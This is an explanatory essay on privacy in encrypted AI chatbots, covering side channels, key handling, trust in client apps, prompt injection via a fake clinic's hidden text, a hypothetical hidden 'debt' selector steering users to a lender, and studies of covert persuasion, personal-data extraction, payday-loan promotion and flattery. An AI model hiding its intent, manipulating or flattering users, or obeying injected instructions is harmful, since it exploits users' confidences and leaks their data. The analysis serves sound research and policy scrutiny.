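| Size of each packet | Reveals token lengths unless the provider pads them | The same for every token |
| Gaps between packets | Can vary with the text | Vary with the load on the server |
| Faster replies from a shared cache | Can reveal another user's prompt | The server can't recognise a match |
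| Number of tokens in the answer | Visible or easy to estimate | Visible unless fixed in advance |
| Time, address and account | Visible | Visible |

The middle column also applies to chatbots that run in TEEs. Their replies leave the protected machine under ordinary encryption, so a provider that watches its own network can try the same attack as the café eavesdropper.

### What hiding the traces costs

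McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences for ordinary traffic. Adding random text to each packet lowered the attack's score against GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent. On OpenAI's service, sending tokens in groups of five lowered it from 98.2 to 94.8 per cent, and mixing in fake packets lowered it from 98.1 to 93.3 per cent but doubled or tripled the traffic. These defences helped GPT-4o mini unusually little, and grouping helped most other models much more. OpenAI and Microsoft have since adopted the random text, and the researchers think it probably makes the attack impractical for now. Packets of one size, sent at a constant rate, would protect users better, but they use more bandwidth and slow the answer.

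Under FHE, the obvious way to hide an answer's length is to make all answers equally long. Bel-0 has room for 385 tokens after a full prompt. At 1.7 tokens per second, generating all of them takes 3 minutes and 46 seconds, compared with about a minute for a 100-token answer. The user can read the real answer as it arrives and ignore the rest, so most of the extra work falls on the server. At Belfort's estimate of 2,800 tokens per dollar, each answer would cost about 14 cents, compared with 3.6 cents for a 100-token answer.

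An option that takes less computation is to allow only a few fixed lengths, say 50, 100, 200 and 385 tokens, and run each answer to the next allowed length. A 120-token answer would take as much work as a 200-token one. The provider learns only which of the four lengths was used, which is at most two bits per answer. In the health app, the provider could still tell the 10-token answer from the 200-token one, so an app with such predictable answers should use a single length for everyone.

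Hiding the user's network address from the provider takes a second company. *Brave adds end-to-end encryption for Leo AI chats* (K, 2026) reports that the browser maker Brave now encrypts some chats with its assistant Leo on the user's device and sends them by Oblivious HTTP to a model in a TEE. Oblivious HTTP routes each request through a relay, which sees the user's address but can't open the request, while the server's side can open the request but sees only the relay's address. The protection lasts as long as the two don't compare records. A subscriber who signs in by name would undo this protection, so the provider also needs a way to check that someone has paid without learning who, such as anonymous credentials, another cryptographic tool.

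Anonymous routing works less well with FHE because the server needs a user's evaluation keys, about 45 gigabytes for Bel-0, before it can compute on their ciphertext. Each request must therefore identify its key set, so the provider can link all requests that use the same set under one pseudonym. The relay hides the user's name and address, but one careless sign-in can attach a name to the whole history. A user who wanted a new identity for each conversation would have to upload a new key set each time, which takes hours on an ordinary connection.

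### One secret key for everyone

If all users shared one set of keys, the server couldn't tell them apart by their keys, but the provider and every user could read everyone's messages. The Bel-0 preview uses shared keys, which Belfort chose to save storage rather than to hide users' identities. With individual keys, it would have to store 45 gigabytes for every visitor.

Belfort has published the seed from which it generated the secret key, so anyone who obtains a ciphertext from the preview can decrypt it. Belfort receives the ciphertexts directly, while other visitors would first have to get past the ordinary encryption on the connection. De Poorter, Belfort's chief executive, wrote in the launch announcement that only the user holds the key, so neither Belfort nor the cloud company can see the data. That describes the system Belfort intends to sell, but it isn't true of the public preview.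 Belfort's chat page suggests trying "a sensitive question", with lab results among its examples, but further down it tells visitors not to submit real sensitive data.

The technology doesn't require a shared key. Belfort says that testers have already run Bel-0 with their own keys, and it plans to have each user's device generate its own key in later releases. But the preview shows that a system can run real FHE from end to end and still keep nothing secret from its provider. A visitor can't tell from an answer whether it was computed under a published key or a private one.

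### Who writes the app that encrypts?

Even with individual keys, a program has to generate the key, encrypt the prompt and decrypt the answer, and the provider usually writes that program. Balsa, Nissenbaum and Park made this the centre of their argument in *Cryptography, Trust and Privacy* (2022). Cryptographers often say that encryption removes the need to trust a service provider. Balsa and colleagues reply that it moves the trust elsewhere, to the people who write, distribute and check the software. (Nissenbaum also developed the theory of contextual integrity.)

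Balsa and colleagues' main example is WhatsApp, where the messaging company supplies the encryption tool meant to keep it out. In the textbook picture, the two people messaging each other choose and install that tool themselves. Meta controls the WhatsApp app and its updates and doesn't publish the app's source code, and a few extra lines of code could send it readable copies of messages. They make the same point about homomorphic encryption, which is promoted as shielding users from the cloud provider but would probably be implemented by that provider.

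They trace what users must trust at each stage of an app's life. Someone designs the protocol, and the proof of security covers only this design. A developer turns the design into code, which may contain a mistake or a back door. A compiler, usually written by somebody else, translates the code into a program. An app store delivers the program, the phone's operating system runs it, and every update repeats these steps.

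A dishonest app could hide a copy of the user's prompt inside the encrypted request, scrambled so that only the provider could recover it. Nobody watching the connection would notice, because a full Bel-0 prompt of about 95 words is some 600 bytes of text, while the encrypted request is about 500,000 bytes that look like noise. The app could also leave the traffic unchanged and generate the user's key from a seed that the provider knows, as the Bel-0 preview does openly.

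A web page is harder to check than an installed app. Bel's chat page encrypts questions with a JavaScript program that the browser fetches from Belfort. Belfort could send one visitor a different program than it sends everyone else, and that visitor would have no installed version to compare it with.

Balsa and colleagues imagine a cryptographer talking to a sceptical user who has to choose between two search engines. DuckDuckGo promises not to record searches, while the fictional CryptoSearch encrypts searches so that it can't read them. The sceptic asks what would stop CryptoSearch from switching the cryptography off, and the cryptographer answers that someone would probably notice the change in the code. The sceptic, who can't read code, concludes that the choice is between trusting the company and trusting the experts.

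### How outsiders could catch a dishonest app

The cryptographer in that dialogue still has a good point, because an app that cheats has to do so on the user's device, where an expert can examine it, while a provider's broken promise may leave no evidence there. The customers of the hacked providers in Moore's canary tests, for example, could not have discovered the theft by examining their own computers.

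Balsa and colleagues recommend three measures that make this easier. The company can publish the source code so that outsiders can look for back doors. It can use reproducible builds, which means that anyone who compiles the published code gets exactly the program that users download. And it can enter the fingerprint of each version in a public log. If the company then sent a special version to one user, it would have to either leave that version out of the log, in which case the user's device could refuse to run it, or include it, in which case anyone could see it and question its purpose. The device's operating system or browser has to check the log, because a dishonest app can't be trusted to check itself.

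Outsiders have less to inspect with FHE than with a TEE, because secrecy hardly depends on the server's software and chips. They still need to inspect the app and the device it runs on.

Better still, the user could get the app from someone other than the provider. An encrypted chatbot with a published protocol could accept requests from any program that follows it, much as a mail server accepts mail from different mail programs. Users could then choose their own encryption tool, as they do in the textbook picture. WhatsApp's users can't, because phone operating systems isolate apps from each other and nobody can add a separate encryption tool to WhatsApp. Balsa and colleagues list open standards and interoperability among their remedies.

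These checks depend on people who often work without pay. Balsa and colleagues note that flaws can go unnoticed for years, and that whoever finds one may prefer to sell it. When they wrote, proving that a large program does what its designers intended was beyond the state of the art. AI has since made such proofs much easier for some kinds of software, but a proof about the source code doesn't show that the user received a program built from that code. A back door aimed at one person is also harder to find than one aimed at everybody, although Balsa and colleagues expect even a targeted back door to be easier to detect than eavesdropping by a company that holds readable messages.

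A provider of encrypted inference could also drop the encryption openly, by choice or under government pressure, as messaging companies could. Balsa and colleagues think that a company that had advertised encryption would damage its reputation more by dropping it than a company that had only made promises would by breaking them. They suggest adding legal consequences, such as contracts with fixed penalties and money held by a neutral party for people who report violations. At a research day held by CNIL, the French data protection authority, Balsa, Nissenbaum and Park (2023) also proposed compulsory outside audits for some technology companies.

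I would put more weight on their argument for closed apps and web pages than for an open app with public logs. 

### An encrypted assistant books a clinic

So far the model has only answered questions. Suppose the user with the blood test now asks an encrypted assistant to find a diabetes clinic with evening appointments, book one of them and pay the deposit.

Under FHE, the server can't carry out the model's instructions, such as "search for diabetes clinics in Leeds", because it holds them as ciphertext. The user's device has to decrypt each instruction, run the search, encrypt the results and send them back as a new request. The outside services need plain text, so almost every step reveals private information to them.

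| Step | Who receives readable information | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The search engine | "Diabetes clinic evening Leeds", with the user's network address |
| Booking | The clinic | Name, phone number and reason for the visit |
| Calendar entry | The calendar company and anyone who shares the calendar | "Diabetes clinic, Tuesday 6 pm" |
| Deposit | The bank and the card company | The clinic's name and the amount |
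| Confirmation | The email company | All of the above |

The clinic has to know why the patient is coming, but the other recipients don't need the diagnosis. The user could hide some of it by calling the calendar entry "appointment" or by paying at the desk, and a careful assistant might do this without being asked. Whether it does depends on how the provider trained and instructed it, not on encryption.

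If the company that runs the encrypted model also owns the search engine, the calendar and the email service, it receives the diagnosis in plain text through each of them without decrypting a prompt. It also decides how the assistant words its searches. One assistant might send "clinics in Leeds" and let the device sort through the results, while another might send "evening diabetes clinic in Leeds for a newly diagnosed 40-year-old smoker with an HbA1c of 7.1". The longer query will probably find a better clinic, so a provider could defend it as good service, but a company that sells advertising would also benefit from the extra personal details.

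In June 2026 Apple announced a new version of Siri that combines personal data from the phone with Google's Gemini models on protected machines. Such an assistant is useful because it knows what is in its owner's messages, including things that other people wrote in confidence. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, point out in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that secure messaging assumes a conversation is private to the people in it. A friend who mentions an illness in an encrypted chat hasn't agreed to let an assistant put it in a restaurant search.

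Actions also expose new timing information to the model's provider. Each action interrupts the conversation, so the server receives a request, waits while the device does something, and then receives another request. The provider could probably tell a booking from a chat by the number and length of the pauses. Bel-0 doesn't have this problem yet because it takes one short prompt and keeps no history, but services that use TEEs can already run models large enough for tasks like booking.

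### Searching without revealing the search

Cryptography can protect the search itself. Private information retrieval lets someone fetch an entry from a database without the database's owner learning which one. In a simple version, a clinic directory has four entries, which for this example are the numbers 12, 7, 30 and 5. The user wants the third. The device encrypts the list (0, 0, 1, 0) and sends it. The server multiplies each encrypted number by the matching entry and adds up the results:

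12 × 0 + 7 × 0 + 30 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 30

The device decrypts the 30. The server sees four ciphertexts that all look like noise. An FHE server uses the same method to look up the token it just chose.

In private retrieval, the server has to process every entry, because skipping one would show that the user didn't want it. This takes little computation for a directory of a few thousand clinics but a great deal for the whole web. A search engine also has to rank pages, which is much harder than fetching a numbered entry. In 2022 Balsa and colleagues judged that private retrieval wasn't efficient enough for a modern search engine. In 2023 Alexandra Henzinger and colleagues built Tiptoe, which searches 360 million web pages without learning the query. Each search took 2.7 seconds and about 60 megabytes of traffic, using 45 servers. Tiptoe ranked results worse than the best ordinary search methods,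 and it handled ideas such as "knee pain" better than exact text such as a street address.

Users can use private retrieval only if the search engine offers it, and one that earns its money from advertising has little reason to. For small collections, it is simpler for the device to download everything and search it locally. A directory of 5,000 clinics at 500 bytes each takes up 2.5 megabytes, and its owner learns only that somebody wanted a list of clinics. Neither method helps with the booking or the deposit, where the recipient has to know what the user wants.

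### Instructions from strangers

An assistant that reads web pages and email also reads text by people who may want the user's data. A fake clinic could put a sentence on its booking page, in white letters on a white background, telling AI assistants to paste the patient's latest lab results into the notes field. If the model follows it, the device decrypts the model's instruction and sends the results. This is called prompt injection, and it still sometimes works even on leading models. The clinic errand needs private data, text from strangers and a way to send things out, the combination that makes prompt injection dangerous. Simon Willison, the programmer who wrote about the Taalas chip, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

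FHE can make the attack harder to notice, because the provider can't scan the page or the model's output for suspicious instructions, so the user's device has to do it. The device could show the user every outgoing message and wait for approval, but people soon approve such requests without reading them. It could block messages that contain numbers from the lab report, but the model might spell a number out, as in "seven point one". It could also let the assistant contact only a short list of trusted services, but that would rule out most clinics. OpenAI has added a "lockdown mode" to ChatGPT that restricts web searches for this reason. Switching it on keeps the lab results safe, but the user then has to find a clinic without the assistant's help.

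## Can a provider's model harm users whose messages it cannot read?

The fake clinic had to slip its instruction into the conversation through a web page, but the provider can influence the conversation far more directly because it supplies the model. If the model reacts to something private in a prompt, its response affects the user even though nobody at the company learns what the private information was.

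### A hidden test inside the encryption

Suppose a user asks an encrypted chatbot how to spend less each month and mentions a credit card debt. The provider has a secret deal with a loan company, so its server prepares two answers. H is honest advice, such as ringing a free debt helpline, and A promotes the loan. The server computes a number b, which is 1 if the prompt mentions debt and 0 if it doesn't, and returns

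b × A + (1 − b) × H

Under encryption, an answer can be a list of numbers that stand for tokens. For example, the first token might be number 40 in A and number 75 in H.

| Prompt | b | First token of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions debt | 1 | 1 × 40 + 0 × 75 = 40 |
| Doesn't mention debt | 0 | 0 × 40 + 1 × 75 = 75 |

The server performs the same operations in both cases and holds b only as a ciphertext, so it can't determine which answer it sent. The user decrypts a fluent reply and has no reason to suspect there was another.

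The server can compute b with nothing but additions and multiplications. Let d₁ be 1 if the first token of the prompt is "debt" and 0 otherwise, and so on for each token. Then

b = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − dₙ)

For "my debt worries me", the values are 0, 1, 0 and 0, so b = 1 − (1 × 0 × 1 × 1) = 1. If the server multiplies the factors in pairs, a 128-token prompt needs only seven multiplications in sequence.

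This crude test would miss "I owe the bank £6,000". A real provider would more likely put an instruction in front of the encrypted prompt, telling the model to recommend the lender to anyone short of money. The server can do this because it can combine its own text with the user's ciphertext. The provider could also train the model to recommend the lender, which would add no computation when the model runs.

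The security proof still holds, because it covers *every model M*, including one with a hidden test. The provider can run such a model without breaking the protocol. It is cheating if it promised a different model, but the user would need a way to check that.

### What a click gives away

The provider learns nothing from the reply itself, but it may learn b from what the user does next. If only A contains a link to the lender, clicking it reveals that the user's prompt mentioned debt. The lender can report the visit to the provider, which can match it to an account.

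Showing the link to some other users as well would protect people only a little. Suppose 500 of 10,000 users mention debt, and the model shows the link to all 500 and to one in 100 of the rest. Then 595 people see it, and 84 per cent of them mentioned debt.

A link can also carry much more than one bit. The model could write the size of the debt and the user's age into the web address, and the user's device would send both in plaintext when the user clicks. If the app loads images automatically, an image address can leak the same details without a click. An app that loads nothing automatically and shows the full address before opening a link would prevent most of these leaks, provided the user checks the address.

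### Advertisers already work this way

ChatGPT's advertisers reach people based on messages that the advertisers can't read. In February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads to US adults on its Free and Go plans. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) explains that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns and runs the auction between advertisers. OpenAI's system writes its own queries to match the ads, and advertisers can't see them, according to *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026). *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026) describes how 404 Media bought two ads to find out what an advertiser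 does control. The outlet supplied "context hints" asking for people who discuss privacy or current technology, and OpenAI's system chose the conversations. Under encrypted inference, the provider would be in the advertiser's position, with a model doing the matching for it.

OpenAI's ads differ from the hidden test because the user can see them. They appear under the answer with a label, and OpenAI promises in *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026), a statement on its Romanian site, that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". The company also keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as health and politics. If OpenAI keeps its promise, the user with the debt gets H, perhaps with a labelled ad beneath it.

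Anthropic has ruled out ads in Claude. Its *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who can't sleep. An assistant without ad income would explore stress, habits and surroundings, while one that depends on ads also has a reason to look for something to sell. This argument suits Anthropic's business, which earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, but it is still sound.

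An ad woven into the answer would be hard to find with ordinary quality tests. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that language models instructed to serve ads lost roughly 2 per cent on some standard benchmarks.

### Steering a purchase

The best evidence on hidden advertising comes from a shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a real catalogue after being told they would receive it. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five leading models. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any books, and which.

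| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would give a rate of 20 per cent, so the search page and the chat format alone had hardly any effect. The instruction to persuade raised the rate. Even the warning and the labels lowered it by only 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but the rate was still twice that of random choice, and only 14.6 per cent of people in that group noticed any bias.

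The chatbots rarely made false statements about the books, so a user who checked every statement would find little wrong. They wrote longer, warmer descriptions of the sponsored books and attached caveats to the others. Sales correlated most strongly with the techniques that played down the alternatives. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that the study has clear limits. E-books are cheap, each person shopped only once, and people may take more care over a loan. But a real advertiser would match products to people instead of picking them at random, which could make the effect larger.

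### Bad advice to someone in debt

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied what models do when the user's interest conflicts with the company's. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated those tests on ten open models and two older OpenAI models. In one test, a travel assistant could offer a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a similar one for $500 to $700, and its instructions mentioned the sponsorship. The open models recommended the expensive flight 46.9 per cent of the time and the OpenAI models 53 per cent.

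Another test closely resembles the hidden selector. The user described money troubles, and the model's instructions told it to promote three sponsors, all payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest. The two OpenAI models promoted them in 200 out of 200 trials, and the open models in 958 out of 1,000. The researchers counted any reply that named one of the lenders or mentioned payday loans, which would include replies that warned against them. After reading 30 replies, they estimated this error at below 2 per cent. That is a small sample for such a precise figure, since finding no errors in 30 replies is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10 per cent. Even an error of that size would leave about nine in ten replies promoting a lender.

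Users could largely avoid being steered to the expensive flight by first asking for a neutral comparison table, a request of about thirty tokens. When they did, the open models recommended the sponsored flight 1 per cent of the time and the OpenAI models never did. A user whose messages are encrypted could ask for the same table, because the model processes the request like any other text. But in these tests the pressure came from a mild hint in the instructions. A provider that trained the bias into its model could also train it to leave the cheapest flight out of the table. Maier and colleagues don't expect price-comparison sites or better-informed users to solve the payday problem either. They see the model's safety training as the only remedy, and the provider does that training.

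### Persuasion that uses personal facts

A model argues more persuasively when it knows something about the person it is debating. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and Gallotti, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as sociodemographic data. The study measured persuasion by comparing participants' agreement before and after each debate. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than a human 64.4 per cent of the time, an 81.2 per cent increase over even odds.

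The advantage depended largely on the personal facts. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study with 820 people, found that GPT-4 without those facts raised the odds by only 21.3 per cent, which was not statistically significant. People debated set topics with strangers, so the figures don't show how far a chatbot could change someone's mind about their own life.

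### Questions that draw people out

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, built chatbots to collect personal information. They combined three open models with four sets of instructions and randomly assigned 502 people to the resulting 12 chatbots. The first set of instructions was ordinary. The second told the chatbot to ask for personal data outright, the third to help first and then ask, and the fourth, called "reciprocal", to offer sympathy, tell short stories about other people and promise confidentiality.

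More than 90 per cent of people who talked to the data-collecting chatbots gave away personal facts, compared with 24 per cent of those who got an optional form. The chatbots that asked for these facts outright and those that asked after helping collected the most, but they also made people wary. Forty participants were confirmed to have given false details, and 33 of them had talked to one of those two kinds. The reciprocal chatbots collected less, but still far more than the ordinary ones, and people trusted both about equally.

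The form is a rather weak comparison because it came before the conversation and people could skip it. The researchers also paid the participants and encouraged them to chat freely. The open models refused a plain request, so the team had to trick them into asking by giving them a role such as detective. A provider wouldn't need the trick because it decides what its model refuses.

Encryption protects people better against this harm than against any of the others. Facts that a user tells an encrypted chatbot stay on the device and in ciphertext, so the provider has much less reason to collect them. It could still want users to share them, because the model can use what a user confides early in a conversation to persuade them later. If a reciprocal chatbot ran under encryption, its promises of confidentiality could be true.

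### Flattery

A model can also harm people by agreeing with them too readily. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later said it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported the same year that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, and that users rated flattering replies higher and trusted them more.

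Without reading any conversations, a provider could produce a model that flatters users. It could release two versions of an encrypted model, count the thumbs-up ratings for each and keep the one with more. The user with an HbA1c of 7.1 per cent might then get a reply that there is nothing to worry about. Anthropic raises a related concern that ads shown beside answers reward a company for the time people spend chatting, although the most useful conversation may be a short one.

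### Would these results hold under encryption?

None of these experiments ran under encryption. The main reason to expect similar results with encryption is that the user would read nearly the same text. Bel-0 departs from the ordinary model only about once in 3,600 tokens, so a 100-token sales pitch would match word for word about 97 per cent of the time. Steering also doesn't require a large model. One of the three models Zhan and colleagues tested was Llama 3 8B, which several of the FHE systems run. In Maier and colleagues' tests, a Qwen model of about the same size recommended the expensive flight in 81 per cent of trials.

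Some results would not apply to today's FHE systems. Bel-0 takes one short prompt and keeps no history, while the conversations that Zhan and colleagues checked by hand averaged about 27 turns. The shopping chatbots used much larger models than Bel-0 and searched a catalogue of 5,495 books. Under FHE, that search would have to run on the user's device or use private retrieval. Services built on TEEs don't have these limits, so the findings should apply to them almost unchanged.

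The studies also don't show how people behave when they know that nobody can read their messages. They might confide more and question the advice less. I know of no experiment that has tested this, but one would be easy to run, since researchers would only have to tell half the participants that the chat was encrypted.

### What a manipulative provider loses

Salvi and colleagues analysed transcripts to find which sales techniques were associated with success. A provider with only ciphertext can't do that, but it can still count results. Suppose it gives two versions of its model to 10,000 users each, and the lender reports 120 new loans from one group and 180 from the other. A gap that large would very rarely arise by chance, so the provider can tell which version sells better, though not why. It could also study paid testers or customers of its unencrypted service.

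OpenAI's original US ad test matched ads to the current topic, past chats and earlier reactions to ads. In August 2026, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) described ads that used only the current conversation, not past chats or memories. With encrypted inference, the provider couldn't keep a readable profile of the user, so nobody could steal one from it or demand one in court. But the app might store a profile on the device and send it, encrypted, with every prompt. The model could then use the profile against the user without the provider seeing it.

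Cox's outlet had earlier revealed that OpenAI's contractors read real users' prompts. Encryption would prevent an employee from searching chats for people to target, such as those who are recently bereaved or in debt. But an employee who already had a target in mind could still attach a special instruction to that person's account, because requests are still linked to accounts on the server.

### What the provider can tell the model

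The provider can also add facts that it knows from elsewhere. For example, its server can insert account details ahead of the encrypted question, such as "this user is 40, lives in Leeds and pays by instalments". Some of the personal facts in Salvi and Gallotti's debates were of this kind. A model could therefore personalise its arguments even when the user's messages contained nothing personal.

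Advertisers can add to what the provider knows. Cox found that they can upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT accounts. A list needs at least 25,000 entries to be used for targeting, and OpenAI told him that it normally deletes the files within 24 hours. Even if prompts were encrypted, a lender could upload a list of its former borrowers, and the chatbot could then promote a new loan to someone who had never mentioned money to it.

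### Is this a privacy problem?

One could object that these harms are a matter of safety or consumer protection rather than privacy. A shop assistant on commission may also give slanted advice, but people don't call that a breach of privacy. Encryption is meant to keep messages secret, and in the hidden test example it does.

The objection holds if the model promotes the loan to everyone, because the harm is then bad advice and doesn't depend on any private fact. But with the hidden test, the model promotes the loan to a user because they confided a debt, and would otherwise have given them honest advice. It uses their disclosure against them, which is much of what people fear when they worry about privacy.

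Contextual integrity, the theory that information should flow in ways that suit its context, gives a less clear answer. The user disclosed a debt on the condition that the information would be used for budgeting advice. A defender of the provider can say that no one received the information, so there was no flow to judge. A critic can reply that it reached a program working for the lender, which used it for another purpose. They disagree about whether a program can be a recipient. Structured transparency avoids that question because its test is whether the information was used only for the agreed purpose. But one still has to ask "ideal for whom?", as Trask and colleagues point out, because the people who design a system decide which purposes count.

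Decisional privacy, the freedom to make personal choices without interference, fits the case better. In *Whalen v. Roe* (1977), a case about a state database of prescriptions, the US Supreme Court distinguished the interest in avoiding disclosure of personal matters from the interest in making certain important decisions independently. The hidden test discloses nothing but interferes with the user's decisions. However, the American doctrine restrains governments, not companies, and concerns decisions such as marriage and contraception. A chatbot that covertly steered pregnant users for or against an abortion would fit the doctrine much better than one that sold loans. Because every advertisement tries to influence a decision, a reasonable limit is to count influence as a privacy harm only when it is hidden and depends on something the person disclosed in confidence.

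### The argument over "privacy-preserving" advertising

Online advertisers had this dispute before chatbots carried ads. Meta and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, proposed measuring whether ads lead to purchases without exposing anyone's browsing. Each device encrypts a record of the ads it has shown and the money its owner has spent, then sends it to two servers that must not pool their data. The servers process the records jointly, alter the data slightly and release results only for groups of people.

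Michael Veale argued in *Adtech’s new clothes might redefine privacy more than they reform profiling* that a system can be confidential without protecting privacy. In his view, most of the harm from profiling comes from shaping what people see and reaching them when they are most suggestible, and this harm continues when companies are "mathematically blindfolded". He wanted legal limits on profiling and personalisation themselves, as well as on data sharing. *PETs and AI*, by De Cristofaro, Shrishak and colleagues, reported on a seminar about a similar worry, "privacy washing", the use of privacy technology to make a practice look better than it is.

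Supporters of the technology reply that advertisers don't need to know who anyone is. Pixel Envy's *What We Talk About When We Talk About Privacy* quotes the analyst Benedict Evans making this argument, though the blog finds parts of his case hollow. The ICO wants to "unlock privacy-preserving alternatives" to the present advertising model, an aim that even a campaign group called commendable in Open Rights Group's *Digital Privacy*. The two sides partly agree, since Veale also wants to end the illegal leakage of browsing data, which these systems would help to do.

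People's own objections give Veale some support. Jerath and Michelozzi's *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in Adtech and Consumers’ Perceived Privacy Violations* discusses a study in which people's sense of violation depended more on how they expected companies to use their data than on whether companies shared it. Privacy technologies reduced that sense somewhat, and ads that ignored people's behaviour, such as contextual ads, reduced it more. The result for contextual ads may not hold in a chatbot, where the context is what the user has just confided rather than a page they are reading.

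A provider could combine the two ideas. Its server would use the hidden test to choose ads under encryption, each device would split its report of which ad it showed into secret shares for two servers, and the lender would pay according to the totals. The provider could then truthfully say that nobody reads its users' chats, while still showing loan ads to people who had mentioned a debt.

European data protection law may offer users a remedy. It restricts companies to using personal data for the purposes they collected it for, and it counts computing on data as processing even if no one reads it. The provider would probably argue that a ciphertext isn't personal data to a company that can't decrypt it. The user could reply that the provider knows whose ciphertext it is and chose what to compute on it.

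## Can users check that the promised model ran?

Bel-0's users have to trust Belfort that Llama 3.1 8B generated the reply. Belfort concedes that its server could run a different model and return the result as a valid encryption. Belfort also points out that conventional cloud AI services don't prove which model ran either.

The earlier toy calculation shows how easily a server can switch models. The client encrypted 3 and 5, and the server was supposed to apply the weights 2 and 4, which gives 26. A server that uses the weights 1 and 1 instead adds the two ciphertexts, (41, 999) and (88, 1997), and returns (129, 2996). The client decrypts this to 2996 − 129 × 17 = 803 and reads the answer as 8. The server could even ignore the client's inputs and return (0, 2600), which decrypts to 26.

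A semi-honest protocol doesn't stop a provider from swapping the model, because its security proof covers what the server learns and assumes that the server runs the right model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money unnoticed, such as using a smaller model under heavy load, rounding the weights more coarsely, cutting off part of a long conversation or shortening the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that a routing service between the user and the developer could also swap the model. Encryption prevents a few of these tricks. For example, an FHE server can't send only the easy questions to a cheaper model, because it can't tell which ones are easy. It can still use the cheaper model for everybody or for certain accounts.

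### Protocols for a server that cheats

Cryptographers have a stricter standard called malicious security. They imagine a trusted go-between that takes the question from the client and the model from the server, runs the model and gives the client the answer. A protocol meets the standard if a cheating server can achieve no more than it could through the go-between.

One way to check is cut-and-choose. In the garbled-circuit example, a cheating server left out the final subtraction and read 26 instead of 17. To guard against this, the client can demand 100 copies of the circuit, pick 50 at random, make the server reveal how it built them, and then run the other 50. If ten of the 100 copies are faulty, the chance that the client opens none of them is about 1 in 1,700. *Dash* (Sander, Berndt and colleagues, 2023) describes a garbled-circuit system that can use cut-and-choose and zero-knowledge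 proofs against cheating, or a TEE instead.

This standard still doesn't settle which model ran, because the server can hand the go-between any model it likes. Dong, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion*, built a protocol to close this gap for batches of questions with short answers, such as diagnoses from X-rays. It works as follows:

1. The client collects T public samples with known answers.
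2. It makes B copies of each of its own R questions, adds the public samples and shuffles everything.
3. Client and server run the whole batch through an ordinary semi-honest protocol, and only the client sees the results.
4. The client checks how many public samples the model got right, and stops if the accuracy is below an agreed threshold. It also stops if the copies of any question received different answers.

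Suppose the client has one X-ray, makes two copies and adds two public ones. To slip a false diagnosis past both checks, the server has to falsify exactly the two copies. There are six ways to pick two items out of four, so it succeeds one time in six. In general, the chance of escape is at most

R ÷ C(RB + T, B)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With eight questions, eight copies of each and 100 public samples, this is less than one in a trillion.

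This check takes extra computation. Those eight questions require 164 runs of the model, or about 20 each. With 512 questions, five copies of each are enough, so each question takes about five runs. For ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, Dong and colleagues measured 8.7 minutes and 10 gigabytes of traffic per image in batches of 512 over a slow network. In batches of eight, each image took 34 minutes. On a speech task, Fusion was 48 times faster than LevioSA, an earlier protocol with malicious security.

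The formula assumes that the server has to guess which items are test samples. A provider could avoid guessing by training a model to get the public samples right and other inputs wrong, much like the hidden test for debt in the previous section. This would work even though the server can't recognise the samples. All copies of a question would then get the same wrong answer, and both checks would pass every time. A hospital can guard against this by testing with its own past patients, whose diagnoses it has confirmed and never published. Even so, good accuracy only shows that the model is good enough, not that it is the promised one.

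Fusion also relies on the underlying protocol to keep the questions secret from a cheating server. Dong and colleagues recommend protocols based on secret sharing because a malicious server can exploit garbled circuits to extract information.

### Test tokens in an encrypted prompt

Fusion doesn't suit chatbots, because written advice has no single correct answer and random token choice makes answers differ even when the server is honest. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) adapts a similar idea to language models. The user inserts three test tokens at random places in the encrypted prompt, and an encrypted attention mask keeps the test tokens and the real prompt from influencing each other. The server returns the model's scores for every position, and the user compares those at the test positions with scores that a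 trusted party computed in advance.

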